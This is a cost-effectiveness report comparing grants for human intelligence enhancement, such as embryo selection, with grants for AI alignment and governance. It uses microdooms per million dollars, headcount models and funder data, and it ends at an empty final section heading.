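# Comparing the cost-effectiveness of human intelligence enhancement with grants for AI alignment and governance

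## What is being compared and in what unit

Human intelligence enhancement, sometimes called human intelligence amplification, means raising the cognitive ability of future children or living adults by biological means. Some people who worry about advanced AI want to fund it because they expect smarter people to have a better chance of working out how to make powerful AI safe or of keeping it under sensible control. Their critics would rather fund AI safety work directly, because enhancement may come too late, cost too much or make matters worse. Both groups want to lower the chance of AI catastrophe, so in principle a donor can compare how much a million dollars would lower it in each case. Much of the difficulty is in expressing the two effects in the same terms.

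### What each grant pays for

Most of the proposals involve reprogenetics, technologies that let parents choose among or change the genomes of their future children. The simplest is embryo selection. A couple going through IVF often has several embryos, and they can choose which to implant based on predicted intelligence. The prediction comes from a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants.

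An enhancement grant can fund births or research. If it funds births, the donor pays for testing, and perhaps IVF, for some number of couples, whose children are then expected to have somewhat higher ability than the children they would otherwise have had. If it funds research, a stronger or cheaper technology exists some years sooner, and this report calls those years the acceleration. Parents then pay for the births that follow, so a modest grant could affect a great many people if uptake is high. Uptake is the share of births, or of adults, for which people use an enhancement once it exists. The cost of births is much easier to estimate than the cost of research, but IVF prices limit how many births a grant can fund, so any large claim for enhancement has to rest on research.

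An alignment grant funds technical research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It can be small. In August 2023, four grantmakers on the funding platform Manifund gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), the group has since grown, merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant. Manifund picked this case as a success, so it doesn't show what a typical grant achieves.

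A governance grant funds policy research, advocacy or institutions meant to make AI development safer or slower. For example, Founders Pledge, which directs donations, gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications to defend the UK's position on AI safety. Such grants add people, projects or political effort to an existing field and can put someone to work this year, whereas enhancement through embryos may add people to that field two decades or more from now.

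Because the field already exists, its average achievement is a poor guide to what the next grant will do. A donor needs to know the marginal value, which is the effect of the next dollar or person added. The donor also needs to know the counterfactual value, which is the difference between the world with the grant and the world without it. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* shows how far this can fall short of a project's visible output. One forecast concerns the Foresight AI Nodes, which have supported AI projects in San Francisco and Berlin since April 2026. The nodes already have a funded cohort that will produce work with or without the grant, so only the additional work counts as the grant's effect. FutureSearch also notes that large institutional funding for a group of researchers reduces what a further small grant to them can change. The first $143,000 for Timaeus may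 have determined whether the group existed at all, but another $143,000 today would make little difference. The same reasoning applies to enhancement research. If a company would have developed a technique two years later anyway, the grant's effect is only to make the technique available two years sooner.

The harm at issue is existential risk, which 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* describes as the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Some sources count only extinction. Grilo, in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, guesses that human extinction would very probably not be an existential catastrophe, partly because he thinks a recovery like the one after the last mass extinction is almost certain. The broader meaning fits this comparison better because both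 kinds of grant aim to prevent, among other outcomes, a world in which people survive but have lost control to AI.

### Three possible units

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. A hundred microdooms make one basis point, or 0.01%. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* stresses that the reduction is absolute, so going from 20% to 10% counts the same as going from 70% to 60%. A commenter there gives probably the best argument for the unit. People who disagree about whether 10^20 or 10^40 humans will ever live have no common measure of what a grant is worth, but they can still agree on how many microdooms it averts.

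Another commenter objects that this works only if they also agree on how long the danger lasts. A microdoom refers to total risk, and work done now may lower only the risk in the present period. SoGive, a charity evaluator, worked through an extreme case in *Thresholds #1: What does good look like for longtermism?*, in which humanity could last another 800,000 years but faces a one-in-six risk of extinction every century. Long-run survival would then be almost impossible. To raise its probability by one basis point, people would have to cut the risk per century to about 11 in 10,000, a reduction of 1,656 basis points sustained for the whole period. If instead nearly all the danger comes from the arrival of advanced AI, lowering the risk in those years by one basis point lowers the total by almost as much. The argument for enhancement as a defence against AI roughly assumes this second case,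 as do the estimates below. On this convention, delaying a catastrophe averts no microdooms unless people use the extra time to make it less likely.

Researcher-equivalents per dollar is a more concrete unit. It measures a grant by the amount of typical researcher labour it adds to the field, and an evaluator can check some of that by counting hires and papers. It can also cover enhancement, by counting the future researchers it produces. Its weak point is the exchange rate between researchers of different ability. In the discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the stated reasoning is that the average scientist has more than ten times the citations of the average PhD. A reader who opened the published parameter files reported that every ability variable equalled one, and asked where the tenfold difference came from. The exchange rate may matter little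 for student programmes, but the case for enhancement depends mostly on how much more an abler researcher achieves. The unit is also awkward for governance, because nobody has a good way to decide how many researchers an opinion poll is worth.

Measuring welfare per dollar, in lives or in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life weighted by health), allows comparison with all other kinds of charity. It would also count any benefits of enhancement to the children, such as better health or higher earnings, which a microdoom count leaves out. A donor who uses microdooms but cares about those benefits would need to add them separately. But measuring existential risk reduction in welfare requires an assumption about how many lives are at stake. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, averting one microdoom is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives, which would cost $40 million at the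 roughly $5,000 per life that the best global health charities need. SoGive's value for averting one basis point of risk ranged from £4 billion, counting only people now alive, to £2.5 × 10^55, counting a vast number of future beings too.

Welfare models of existential risk also tend to include a risk estimate. *Introducing Impact List* describes a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. For existential risks, its model starts with the cost of changing an event's probability by one in a million, then multiplies by the number of people affected, the welfare change per person and the duration. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* similarly estimates the value of one early-career researcher from the level of AI risk, its tractability, the researcher's replaceability and the population at stake. The result is equivalent to donating a few million dollars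 a year, but it is very sensitive to inputs that nobody knows. When comparing two ways of reducing AI risk, the factors applied after the change in probability are the same for both, so including them only adds noise. The rest of this report therefore uses microdooms per million dollars.

### The general equation

For a grant that brings a technology forward, the expected effect per million dollars is the probability of technical success, times the acceleration, times the benefit of each year gained, times the net sign, divided by the cost:

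E = (p × A × b × s) / C

Here p is the chance that the research works, A the acceleration in years if it does, b the microdooms averted for each year gained, and C the cost in millions of dollars. The net sign, s, accounts for sign risk, which is the chance q that an intervention raises the risk it was meant to lower. If h is the size of the harm relative to the benefit, then s = (1 − q) − q × h. When harm and benefit are equal in size, a 10% chance of harm gives s = 0.8, a 45% chance gives 0.1, and above 50% the grant does more harm than good in expectation.

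As an example with invented numbers, a $20 million project might have a 20% chance of success, an acceleration of one year, a benefit of 50 microdooms per year gained and a net sign of 0.8. It would avert 0.2 × 1 × 50 × 0.8 = 8 microdooms in expectation, or 0.4 per million dollars.

Most of the uncertainty is in b. For enhancement, b has to account for the size of the ability gain, the uptake, the share of enhanced people who go on to work on AI safety, and the possibility that the outcome of AI development is decided before they grow up. That possibility depends on the annual hazard, which is the probability that AI catastrophe arrives within the next year given that it has not yet happened. If a grant pays for births directly, the number of births times the benefit of each replaces A × b. For alignment and governance, a single estimate of the risk reduction if the project succeeds can also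 replace A × b, as long as it excludes any reduction that would have happened anyway.

### What a reduction costs and what it is worth

Many published figures in this area look like costs but are valuations. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), a review that the forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere wrote some years before he posted it, separates three questions: how much the world is worth in dollars, what a donor should pay if a life saved from extinction is worth the same $5,000 or so as a life saved from malaria, and how much risk reduction the donor's money can actually buy. As an example, Sempere once valued his headphones at $6,000 to $100,000 for what they did for his mood and work, but he would be foolish to pay that much because excellent ones cost less than $500.

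A choice between ways of reducing AI risk depends on the last question. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* is one of the valuations. It starts from the $10 million that US policymakers put on a life and infers that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that some charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the policymakers' figure. Both figures can be right, because $10 million is the value placed on a life and $5,000 is what it costs those charities to save one.

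*How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off...* (2021), a much-cited forum thread by the researcher Linch, contains both kinds of answer. It asks how much money a 0.01% (one basis point) cut in existential risk is worth to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given budget. Linch was comfortable funding a well-supported cut of one basis point at $100 million, would go to about $300 million if the opportunity was urgent, and leaned against $1 billion. Zach Stein-Perlman began at $50 million, but lowered his figure to $25 million for well-directed money after deciding that he would not take $100 million away from existing organisations in exchange for one basis point. Simon Skade guessed that if the movement lost $2 billion, existential risk over the next century would rise by 0.13 percentage points, which works out to $154 million per basis point.

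Other respondents started from the value of what extinction would destroy. Khorton multiplied 7 billion people by $5,000 and by 0.01% and reached $3.5 billion. Sempere himself, at the time, added future generations with a discount rate and reached $70 billion to $333 billion. Linch objected to another commenter's formula of this type on the grounds that cost is not value and that the movement had nowhere near that much money. The commenter gave the textbook reply that a funder whose budget can't cover every good project should allocate it to achieve the most. For anyone with a finite budget, I think the bar is therefore whatever the best alternative grant achieves.

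The price-like answers cluster between about $25 million and $1 billion, but the agreement is weaker than that range suggests. William Kiely got $34 million to $340 million by working backwards from someone else's guess about one fund, and called his own method wrong. Linch added a note in 2022 saying that his figures were off-the-cuff, that he now saw more reasons to go higher than lower, and that he worried people would build on them. SoGive did build on them, taking the median of the thread and similar collections, about $1 billion, as its tentative threshold of £750 million per basis point.

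### Published yardsticks in the common unit

The number of microdooms per million dollars is 100 divided by the cost of a basis point in millions of dollars. For example, one basis point for $100 million is one microdoom per million dollars.

The best-known cost range is close to useless as evidence about the next AI safety grant, because none of the underlying data concern AI. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) puts the annual cost of lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01% at $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion. The low end comes from geoengineering against extreme climate change and the high end from cutting carbon emissions, with asteroid defence in between at $58 billion. If the cost were paid only once, the range would imply about 0.09 down to 0.00003 microdooms per million dollars. But the cost recurs every year from 2015 to 2100 for a single reduction, so the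 total, without discounting, is about 85 times higher. Other features may make the figures too high. The spending also prevents many smaller disasters, and the figures describe complete solutions, including the last and most expensive steps. AI Impacts says they may overstate the cost of a small addition to a neglected field.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, calculated a different kind of threshold. If only the next few generations count, an existential-risk project has to reduce risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars (0.15 microdooms per million) to do ten times as much good as the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. A grant could easily exceed this threshold and still be less cost-effective than another AI safety grant. A separate Rethink Priorities model assumes by default that spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces risk by 0.6%.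 Sempere's review gives this as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but the inputs imply $133 million to $333 million.

| Yardstick | Cost of one basis point | Microdooms per $1M | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 thread, Stein-Perlman | $25M–$50M | 4–2 | Price, by judgement |
| 2021 thread, Linch | $100M–$1B | 1–0.1 | Funding bar |
| Rethink Priorities, model defaults | $133M–$333M | 0.75–0.3 | Illustration |
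| Grilo, median of collected bars | about $460M | 0.22 | Funding bar |
| Rethink Priorities, threshold | about $670M | 0.15 | Bar for beating bed nets tenfold |
| 2021 thread, Khorton | $3.5B | 0.03 | Value of present lives |
| 2021 thread, Sempere | $70B–$333B | 0.001–0.0003 | Value with future lives |
| AI Impacts, one year's cost | $1.1B–$3.5T | 0.09–0.00003 | Average cost, other risks |
| AI Impacts, all years | $94B–$300T | 0.001–0.0000003 | Average cost, other risks |

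### Ways of estimating, and which are usable

None of these figures comes from measuring a grant's effect on the risk, and Sempere explains why none could. Of the ten strategies he considers, randomised trials are impossible because nobody can run the world twice and compare the number of catastrophes. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among everyone who contributed, would need even more copies of the world. Natural experiments are possible but unlikely. One could compare applicants who just got into a fellowship with those who just missed, but the samples are small.

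Sempere gives low ratings to some methods that funders use all the time. He rejects scoring rubrics because a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as good. He accepts expert intuition in moderation, and does not much like copying other funders, who have their own constraints and may themselves be copying others.

Only two strategies get a plain yes: estimating intermediate outputs, such as quality-adjusted papers or policy meetings, and setting thresholds that make a decision obvious. Asking people how they value projects relative to one another gets a "maybe", as does estimating the reduction in existential risk directly, by putting a probability on each step from grant to outcome. Comparing embryo research with alignment research requires direct estimation, because the two share hardly any intermediate outputs. Sempere fairly warns that if the method is pushed far enough,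 even the person doing the calculations may stop believing them.

His own thresholds provide two reference points for the comparison. He gets the ambitious one by dividing the money available for reducing existential risk, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, by the total risk, which he put at 7% to 30%. This gives about $5.4 million per basis point, or 18.5 microdooms per million dollars, and he would enthusiastically fund anything that good. For the minimum, he imagines 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain. That costs about $3 billion per basis point, or 0.03 microdooms per million dollars, and he would reject anything worse.

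Sempere places ordinary technical AI safety research, the relevant comparison here, in between. He assumes the whole field has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and divides the field's estimated cost by that reduction. The cost estimate assumes 300 to 10,000 people working for three to seven years each, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. The result is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $26.7 million, or 3.7 microdooms per million dollars. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected the field was smaller and had achieved more. The estimate is an average over the field, not a marginal value, although Sempere thinks a selective training programme such as MATS does at least as well as the average.

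The same model shows why the unit should be effect per dollar rather than dollars per effect. Its mean cost is about $94 billion per basis point, thousands of times the median, because in a few simulated cases the field achieves almost nothing and the cost per basis point becomes enormous. Inverting that mean gives 0.001 microdooms per million dollars, whereas the mean effect is 13.6 microdooms per million dollars. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction should use the mean effect, though it depends heavily on the optimistic cases.

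Sempere is also unsure that the field's effect has been positive. The rationality community, from which much AI safety work grew, played a part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and less scrupulous people may have learned from its warnings that AI was worth building. Estimates for alignment grants, like those for enhancement, should therefore account for the possibility that the net effect is negative. The benchmark also depends on how much funding alignment already has. If another billionaire paid for all the plausible technical research, the next dollar spent on alignment would achieve less, and an enhancement grant would compare more favorably without having become more effective.

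## The comparisons made so far and how they were reached

People have compared enhancement with AI safety grants mostly in online discussions and mostly without numbers. The closest to a quantitative comparison is one advocate's estimate of what enhancement could achieve, which leaves out the cost. One funder has also divided a budget between the two. This is weak evidence about which kind of grant is better, but it shows fairly clearly what the two sides disagree about.

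### Benson-Tilsen's judgement

The strongest claim for enhancement comes from the discussion under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026), a forum post that urges effective altruists to take the field seriously. Benson-Tilsen researched alignment for about a decade, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and now works on reprogenetics. A reader asked him whether an extra dollar for enhancement would do more against AI risk than an extra dollar for alignment. He replied that, compared with alignment research, the marginal dollar is "much better spent" on enhancement, on supporting a global ban on research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or on both. He called this a controversial opinion and offered no calculation.

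His main reason is that alignment is too hard for the people now working on it. He thinks they are nowhere near solving it in time and that more resources currently make almost no difference. If he is right, the benefit of a further alignment grant is close to zero, and almost anything that lowers the risk at all is a better buy. But beating an alignment grant would then be very little evidence of how good enhancement is. A donor who thinks alignment research is making even slow progress needs another reason to agree with him.

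His answer also leaves open how enhancement compares with a ban. In the post itself, he calls a pause the top priority and treats enhancement as the way out that humanity will still need in the long run. He thinks some of the enhanced children might solve alignment or find another way to make the world safe, but he doesn't know which possibility accounts for more of the benefit.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 would lower existential risk by something like a percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, even if AGI will probably arrive within 15 years. The ten-year acceleration would have to cost no more than about $2.7 billion to match Sempere's median for technical AI safety research (3.7 microdooms per million dollars), or about $735 million to match his mean (13.6). Benson-Tilsen doesn't estimate what the acceleration would cost, and his percentage point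 assumes that enhancement provides a way out once it arrives.

He suspects that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of MIRI's leading figures, would agree with him about the marginal dollar. Both have supported enhancement in print. Yudkowsky's plan is to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence in the near and medium term, and to augment human intelligence. Someone could accept that plan and still think the marginal dollar should go to the ban, because without it the enhanced children might well grow up too late to help.

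When the reader pressed him, Benson-Tilsen asked only that some effective altruists investigate whether enhancement could deserve substantially more investment. His judgement about the marginal dollar would justify asking for much more than that.

### The headcount argument

Benson-Tilsen's other reason is that hardly anybody works on enhancement. Elsewhere he asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the 3rd working on accelerating enhancement. The contrast is effective, but it relies on an assumption about how quickly returns diminish.

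A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of a field's headcount adds the same amount of value. If V is the value a field produces, n its headcount and T a measure of how much it could achieve, then:

V = T × ln(n), so the next person adds about T / n

If T is the same in both fields, the 3rd person in enhancement is worth a thousand times as much as the 3,000th in AI safety. Doubling the enhancement field would take three more people, while doubling AI safety would take another 3,000. So the next person should go to enhancement if doubling that field would avert more than a thousandth of what doubling AI safety would.

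Several discounts to T for enhancement make that test harder than it sounds. Suppose the research has a 10% chance of working and a 25% chance of producing results in time to matter, and possible harm halves its expected value. Together these factors multiply to 1/80, which cuts the thousandfold advantage to 12.5. If enhancement that works, comes in time and does no harm could still achieve only 8% as much as alignment research, the advantage disappears. I made these numbers up, but none of them is extreme, and a lower chance of arriving in time would put alignment well ahead.

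Headcount doesn't explain Benson-Tilsen's own priorities either. By the same formula, the 3rd person working on enhancement contributes 100 times as much as the 300th working on regulation, yet he puts a pause first. Presumably he thinks a pause could achieve far more than enhancement could.

It is also unclear whether three is the right number. Benson-Tilsen's case for the feasibility of reprogenetics relies on statistical genetics, reproductive science and stem cell biology, large fields that make progress without help from people worried about AI. He adds that nearly the same technology can be used to reduce disease risk, so parents, companies and scientists already have reasons to develop it. This makes success more likely, but it also reduces the acceleration a donor can take credit for.

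His answer, in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), which he posted as TsviBT, is to look for neglected work that would complete a technology when combined with what mainstream fields already produce. His list includes engineering whole chromosomes and the epigenetics of egg and sperm cells. This is a sensible way to choose projects, but it makes the value of the third person depend on whether that person can fill one of the gaps. Logarithmic returns are also least believable when a field is nearly empty, since a stem cell project, for example, may achieve nothing until it has a laboratory and a full team.

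If additional alignment research is nearly useless, as Benson-Tilsen believes, the headcount argument is unnecessary. It matters mainly to people who disagree with him, and they also tend to think T is large for alignment.

### Enhancement or automated safety research

The fullest statement of the opposing case is in the 2025 discussion of "How to Make Superbabies", an essay on genetic enhancement by the pseudonymous writer GeneSmith. One sceptic began by arguing that there is no reason to think anyone could motivate enhanced people to work on AI risk better than people can motivate each other now. The sceptic then argued that AI able to automate almost everything would probably arrive within 15 to 20 years, and possibly within 5 to 10, while advances in embryo editing would not transfer to adults.

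A defender of the project replied that the second objection was weaker than it looked. A two-thirds chance that AGI makes the work irrelevant divides its expected value by three, and estimates of the chance of success, the size of the success and the cost can each be wrong by much more than a factor of three. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumed chance of irrelevance, since a 95% chance divides the value by 20 and a 99% chance divides it by 100. The defender also made the fair point that the sceptic hadn't named anything better to fund.

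The sceptic then proposed preparing AI systems to do safety research. People would do enough alignment and control work to trust or at least contain those systems, then hand over most of the remaining problem to them. The sceptic expected this to be more likely to succeed than genetic enhancement and moderately more cost-effective, and expected a success to be worth several orders of magnitude more. The respondent conceded that automated safety research was a well-targeted approach if AI was coming as soon as the sceptic thought.

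"Several orders of magnitude" is a stronger claim than it may seem, because no programme can avert more than the total risk. If that risk is 20%, a complete solution averts 200,000 microdooms. A successful enhancement programme would be worth a thousandth of that if it averted only 200 microdooms, but Benson-Tilsen's figure of one percentage point is 10,000, or 50 times as many. Much of the gap is probably due to timing, because the sceptic expects the outcome to be settled before enhanced children could contribute.

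Even a long pause in AI development, which would remove most of the timing objection, wouldn't make enhancement the sceptic's first choice. One participant said that if international cooperation did produce a pause, people should make later generations more able, through research, better institutions or genetics. The sceptic would instead use the pause for government-funded alignment research, or for building AI that can safely automate such research. Without a race between countries, developers could afford to spend much more on safety.

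Another participant suggested that Yudkowsky might give his own plan less than a 5% chance of success and the sceptic's plan far less than 1%. If so, Yudkowsky and the sceptic disagree about how hard alignment is, and a more careful estimate of the cost of embryo research wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

The best reply to the sceptic concerned marginal value. One supporter granted that the sceptic was probably right about the cheapest strategy in general, but asked how far $4 million would go in automated safety research. If there is a freeze, the supporter argued, the major AI companies will already be putting enormous amounts of money and talent into that research, which will become more useful as AI gets more capable. GeneSmith's project has much less money and talent behind it and gains more from an early start.

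The sceptic was talking about T in the formula above, and the supporter about n. They could both be right, and neither gave the numbers needed to divide one by the other. The point about company funding holds only where companies pay for the same work a donor would. A donor who can find safety research that companies neglect, or don't want to do, is still near the start of the curve.

### Average intelligence or exceptional people

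The choice of unit causes some of the disagreement. A commenter on *New cause area* claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, can raise IQ for less than about $1 per point, and doubted that anyone would find a better intervention. Benson-Tilsen called this fantastic if true, but he mainly wants more extremely intelligent people, because he thinks humanity is short of good ideas. The commenter replied that the world may be limited more by its ability to carry out the ideas it already has, which would call for higher average intelligence.

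As a rough calculation, if a million children gained one IQ point each for a total of $1 million, and their scores otherwise followed the standard bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 330 more of them would score above 145. That is roughly $3,000 per additional person, which is very cheap. But the number scoring above 175 would rise by only about 0.1, or about one person for every eight million children. The bell curve is unreliable that far from the mean, and children in places with heavy lead exposure may have little chance of becoming AI researchers. Even so, the same grant looks excellent or nearly useless depending on the level of ability that AI safety needs.

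Writing as TsviBT, Benson-Tilsen describes the goal of intelligence enhancement as letting people be geniuses, or world-class geniuses, if they choose. He is not very interested in projects that could at best increase brainpower slightly, although he would consider one with a decent chance of a small but real gain.

Comparing IQ points or geniuses per dollar with an alignment grant requires an estimate of how many of the enhanced people would work on AI risk. Another commenter on *New cause area* doubted that many would, and asked what percentage of the world's smartest people focus on it now. The commenter also expected the first users to be a tiny number of rich parents whose children already had above-average prospects. Benson-Tilsen agrees about the very first users, but is confident that the technology would become affordable for many families, quite possibly cheaper than IVF is today.

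### Enhancement as a hedge

Some people take a middle position and would give enhancement a small share of the money. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post called enhancement a "secondary strategy". In the commenter's view, safe AI comes first and could later help people develop enhancement faster and more safely than they could alone. The commenter also thought that putting some money into enhancement in the meantime would diversify the portfolio, and that a modest investment would be easier to defend in public than making enhancement a top cause.

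Diversification has no value in itself for a donor who wants to minimise the probability of catastrophe. Investors diversify because a large loss would hurt them more than an equal gain would help. But each microdoom averted counts the same, so a small donor should give everything to whichever option averts more microdooms per dollar. Diminishing returns are a better reason to split the money. Once a large funder has made the best alignment grants, the next one may be worse than the first good grant for enhancement. Benson-Tilsen points out that if uncoordinated donors each compare two causes and support the more important one, the other gets almost nothing, even when its first few grants would have been the best available.

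Enhancement also covers only some of the cases where the main bet fails. It could help if alignment proves too hard and AGI comes late, or if governments hold AGI back for decades. Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics would be almost totally useless if AGI arrives within 15 years.

Funding human intelligence enhancement may do some harm that does not shrink with the size of the grant. A commenter on *New cause area* argued that reopening debates about eugenics harms effective altruists' work in poorer countries and drives away people who would otherwise join the movement. Benson-Tilsen replied that he opposes eugenics and wants individual couples to decide for themselves, but he acknowledged that newcomers might not be able to tell the difference. If even a small grant attracts most of this controversy, making one as a hedge is less worthwhile than it looks, because it brings much of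 the harm and little of the benefit.

### What one funder did

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. It planned to give a tenth of this, $2 million to $4 million, to human self-enhancement and empowerment. The stated reasoning is that enhancement, especially of intelligence, offers humans another way to keep pace with AI.

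That tenth shouldn't be read as an estimate of relative value, because climate change and animal welfare each have a themed round of the same size. The fund describes the three rounds as a way to broaden its giving to work that may not have found support before. Only a theme's own evaluators review its applications, so nobody has to choose between an enhancement project and an alignment project. Benson-Tilsen is one of the evaluators for self-enhancement, though he doesn't have the final say. He would like to see funding for, among other things, research on how strong enhancement affects existential risk from AGI. He thinks his own essays leave a lot of work to do on that question.

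The 2025 round was closer to a real comparison. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators, including Soares, specified how much they valued each further dollar to each applicant (a marginal utility function). The resulting recommendations included $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, which is trying to make human eggs from stem cells, a technique that could support reprogenetics. The alignment group Timaeus got $276,000 and the training programme MATS $289,000. A larger grant doesn't imply a higher value per dollar, since applicants differ in how much money they can use. But the result suggests that at least some evaluators thought the first dollars for Ovelle were competitive with further dollars for AI safety groups.

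The evaluators in the main track recommended $559,000 of Ovelle's total, and the remaining $108,000 came from a calculation that averaged everyone's functions. The evaluators in the two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness, recommended nothing for Ovelle. Lab-grown eggs could also help infertile couples, so the grant may have been made partly for benefits other than lower AI risk.

Even $2 million would be a lot of money for a field of three people. At $150,000 a year each, the top of the salary range in Sempere's model, the 2026 budget would pay for 13 to 27 people for a year. Under the logarithmic formula, adding them to the field would make the next person worth a fifth to a tenth as much as before. Laboratory costs would reduce the number of people, but the headcount advantage is fragile if one funding round can use up so much of it.

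The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to announce its grant recommendations for self-enhancement by the end of November 2026. As of early December, none appear to be public. The final sum could be well outside the planned range. In 2025, the fund estimated $10 million to $20 million for the whole round and then recommended $34.33 million.

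## Estimating what a marginal alignment grant achieves

We can't use the headcount formula, V = T × ln(n), to rank enhancement against AI safety without an estimate of T, which measures how much a field could achieve. A few people have tried to estimate it for AI safety. They guess how much the whole field could accomplish, use that to estimate the effect of one more person, and then estimate what that person costs. They disagree mostly about the initial guess and the cost.

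### Three models of one more career

The clearest attempt is still *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023), which contains three models of the AI safety workforce, then about 350 people. It describes the models as "extremely naive and simple", and they assume that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

The logarithmic model supposes that a workforce of an "ideal" size, 100,000 people, would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having no workforce at all, with logarithmic returns on the way there. The value of one more career is then:

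0.20 / ln(100,000) / 350 = 0.20 / 11.51 / 350 ≈ 0.0000496

That is just under 50 microdooms; the post gives 49. The first division gives T, about 17,400 microdooms, and the second gives the value of the next person. The ideal size has little effect because only its logarithm appears in the formula. Raising it a hundredfold, to 10 million, lowers the result to about 36 microdooms.

The model also implies that the first 350 people had already removed about 10 of the 20 percentage points of risk, because the logarithm of 350 is about half the logarithm of 100,000. Anyone who doubts that the small field of 2023 had cut the risk that much should also doubt the estimate of 49 microdooms.

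The Pareto model divides this assumed 10-point reduction very unequally, with 10% of the people accounting for 90% of the impact. The mean is 0.10 / 350, or 286 microdooms per person, but the median is only 31, and even the 90th percentile, 269, is below the mean. These figures describe people already in the field. A grant that added a random person from the same distribution would have an expected impact equal to the mean, but the most productive people are probably the most likely to have joined without a grant. If so, the typical addition is closer to the median, about a ninth of the mean.

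In the linear model, growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points at a constant rate, so each career averts about 10 microdooms. This was the lowest of the three estimates in 2023, but it stays the same as the field grows, while the logarithmic estimate drops below 10 once the field has more than about 1,700 people.

### The current headcount

The field has grown a lot since then. For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed every organisation he could find and estimated its staff, mostly from its website. His estimates came to 620 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 489 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, for a total of 1,109. The technical side was growing by about 21% a year. Some entries are too high. Apart Research appears twice, and a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought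 that maybe a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work.

The omissions are probably larger. McAleese put the number of technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 85 in total. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Many academics are missing too. By one automated count, two of the main machine-learning conferences accepted 999 AI safety papers in 2026. Of the 954 with retrievable text, only 150 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder.

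In a comment on lukeprog's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's trend to about 1,400 people in May 2026. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, replied that this was probably an underestimate because McAleese had missed academics and company staff. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates 2,000 to 3,500 for 2025, although its source apparently says only that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks. A headcount of 3,000 is plausible if it includes academics. In the logarithmic model, that headcount reduces the value of one more career from 49 microdooms to about 6.

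### The assumed 20 points

Uncertainty about headcount changes the result by a factor of about three. The 20-point achievable reduction matters much more, because the result is proportional to it and the post gives no evidence for it. The table shows microdooms per added career in the logarithmic model.

| Workforce | 20 points achievable | 5 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (2023 model) | 49.6 | 12.4 | 2.5 |
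| 1,109 (McAleese) | 15.7 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,400 (Abramovitch) | 12.4 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 3,000 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The post concludes that, under every model, adding one more professional averts at least one microdoom. This no longer holds once the field reaches 3,000 people if the most it could ever reduce risk by is one or two percentage points.

Sempere's assumption that technical AI safety has so far reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2% implies a much lower value. With logarithmic returns, the next person to join a field of n people adds the average person's contribution divided by ln(n), or about an eighth of the average in a field of 3,000. His range then gives 0.004 to 0.8 microdooms per added career. The same correction lowers his median from 3.7 microdooms per million dollars to about 0.5 at the margin.

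A more recent estimate, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, assumes that each doubling of cumulative research lowers the risk by 5% of its current level. This is also a guess, the low end of the 5% to 10% range a forum commenter suggested. The published version put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.75% and attributed the figure to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%, and the author, a first-year university student, added a correction. At 25%, a doubling lowers the risk by 1.25 percentage points. The logarithmic microdoom model gives a similar figure, 1.2, but both are guesses.

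They still give very different values for one career. With the corrected risk, the student's inputs imply about 0.6 microdooms, compared with 16 in the logarithmic model at McAleese's headcount. The student expects a new graduate to have only 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence arrives, and counts these as 1.7 years of average research out of a field total of roughly 15,000. This accounts for a factor of eight in the difference. The rest is mostly because the student credits the new researcher with only 30% of the work, on the grounds that someone else might have filled the post.

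### From careers to dollars

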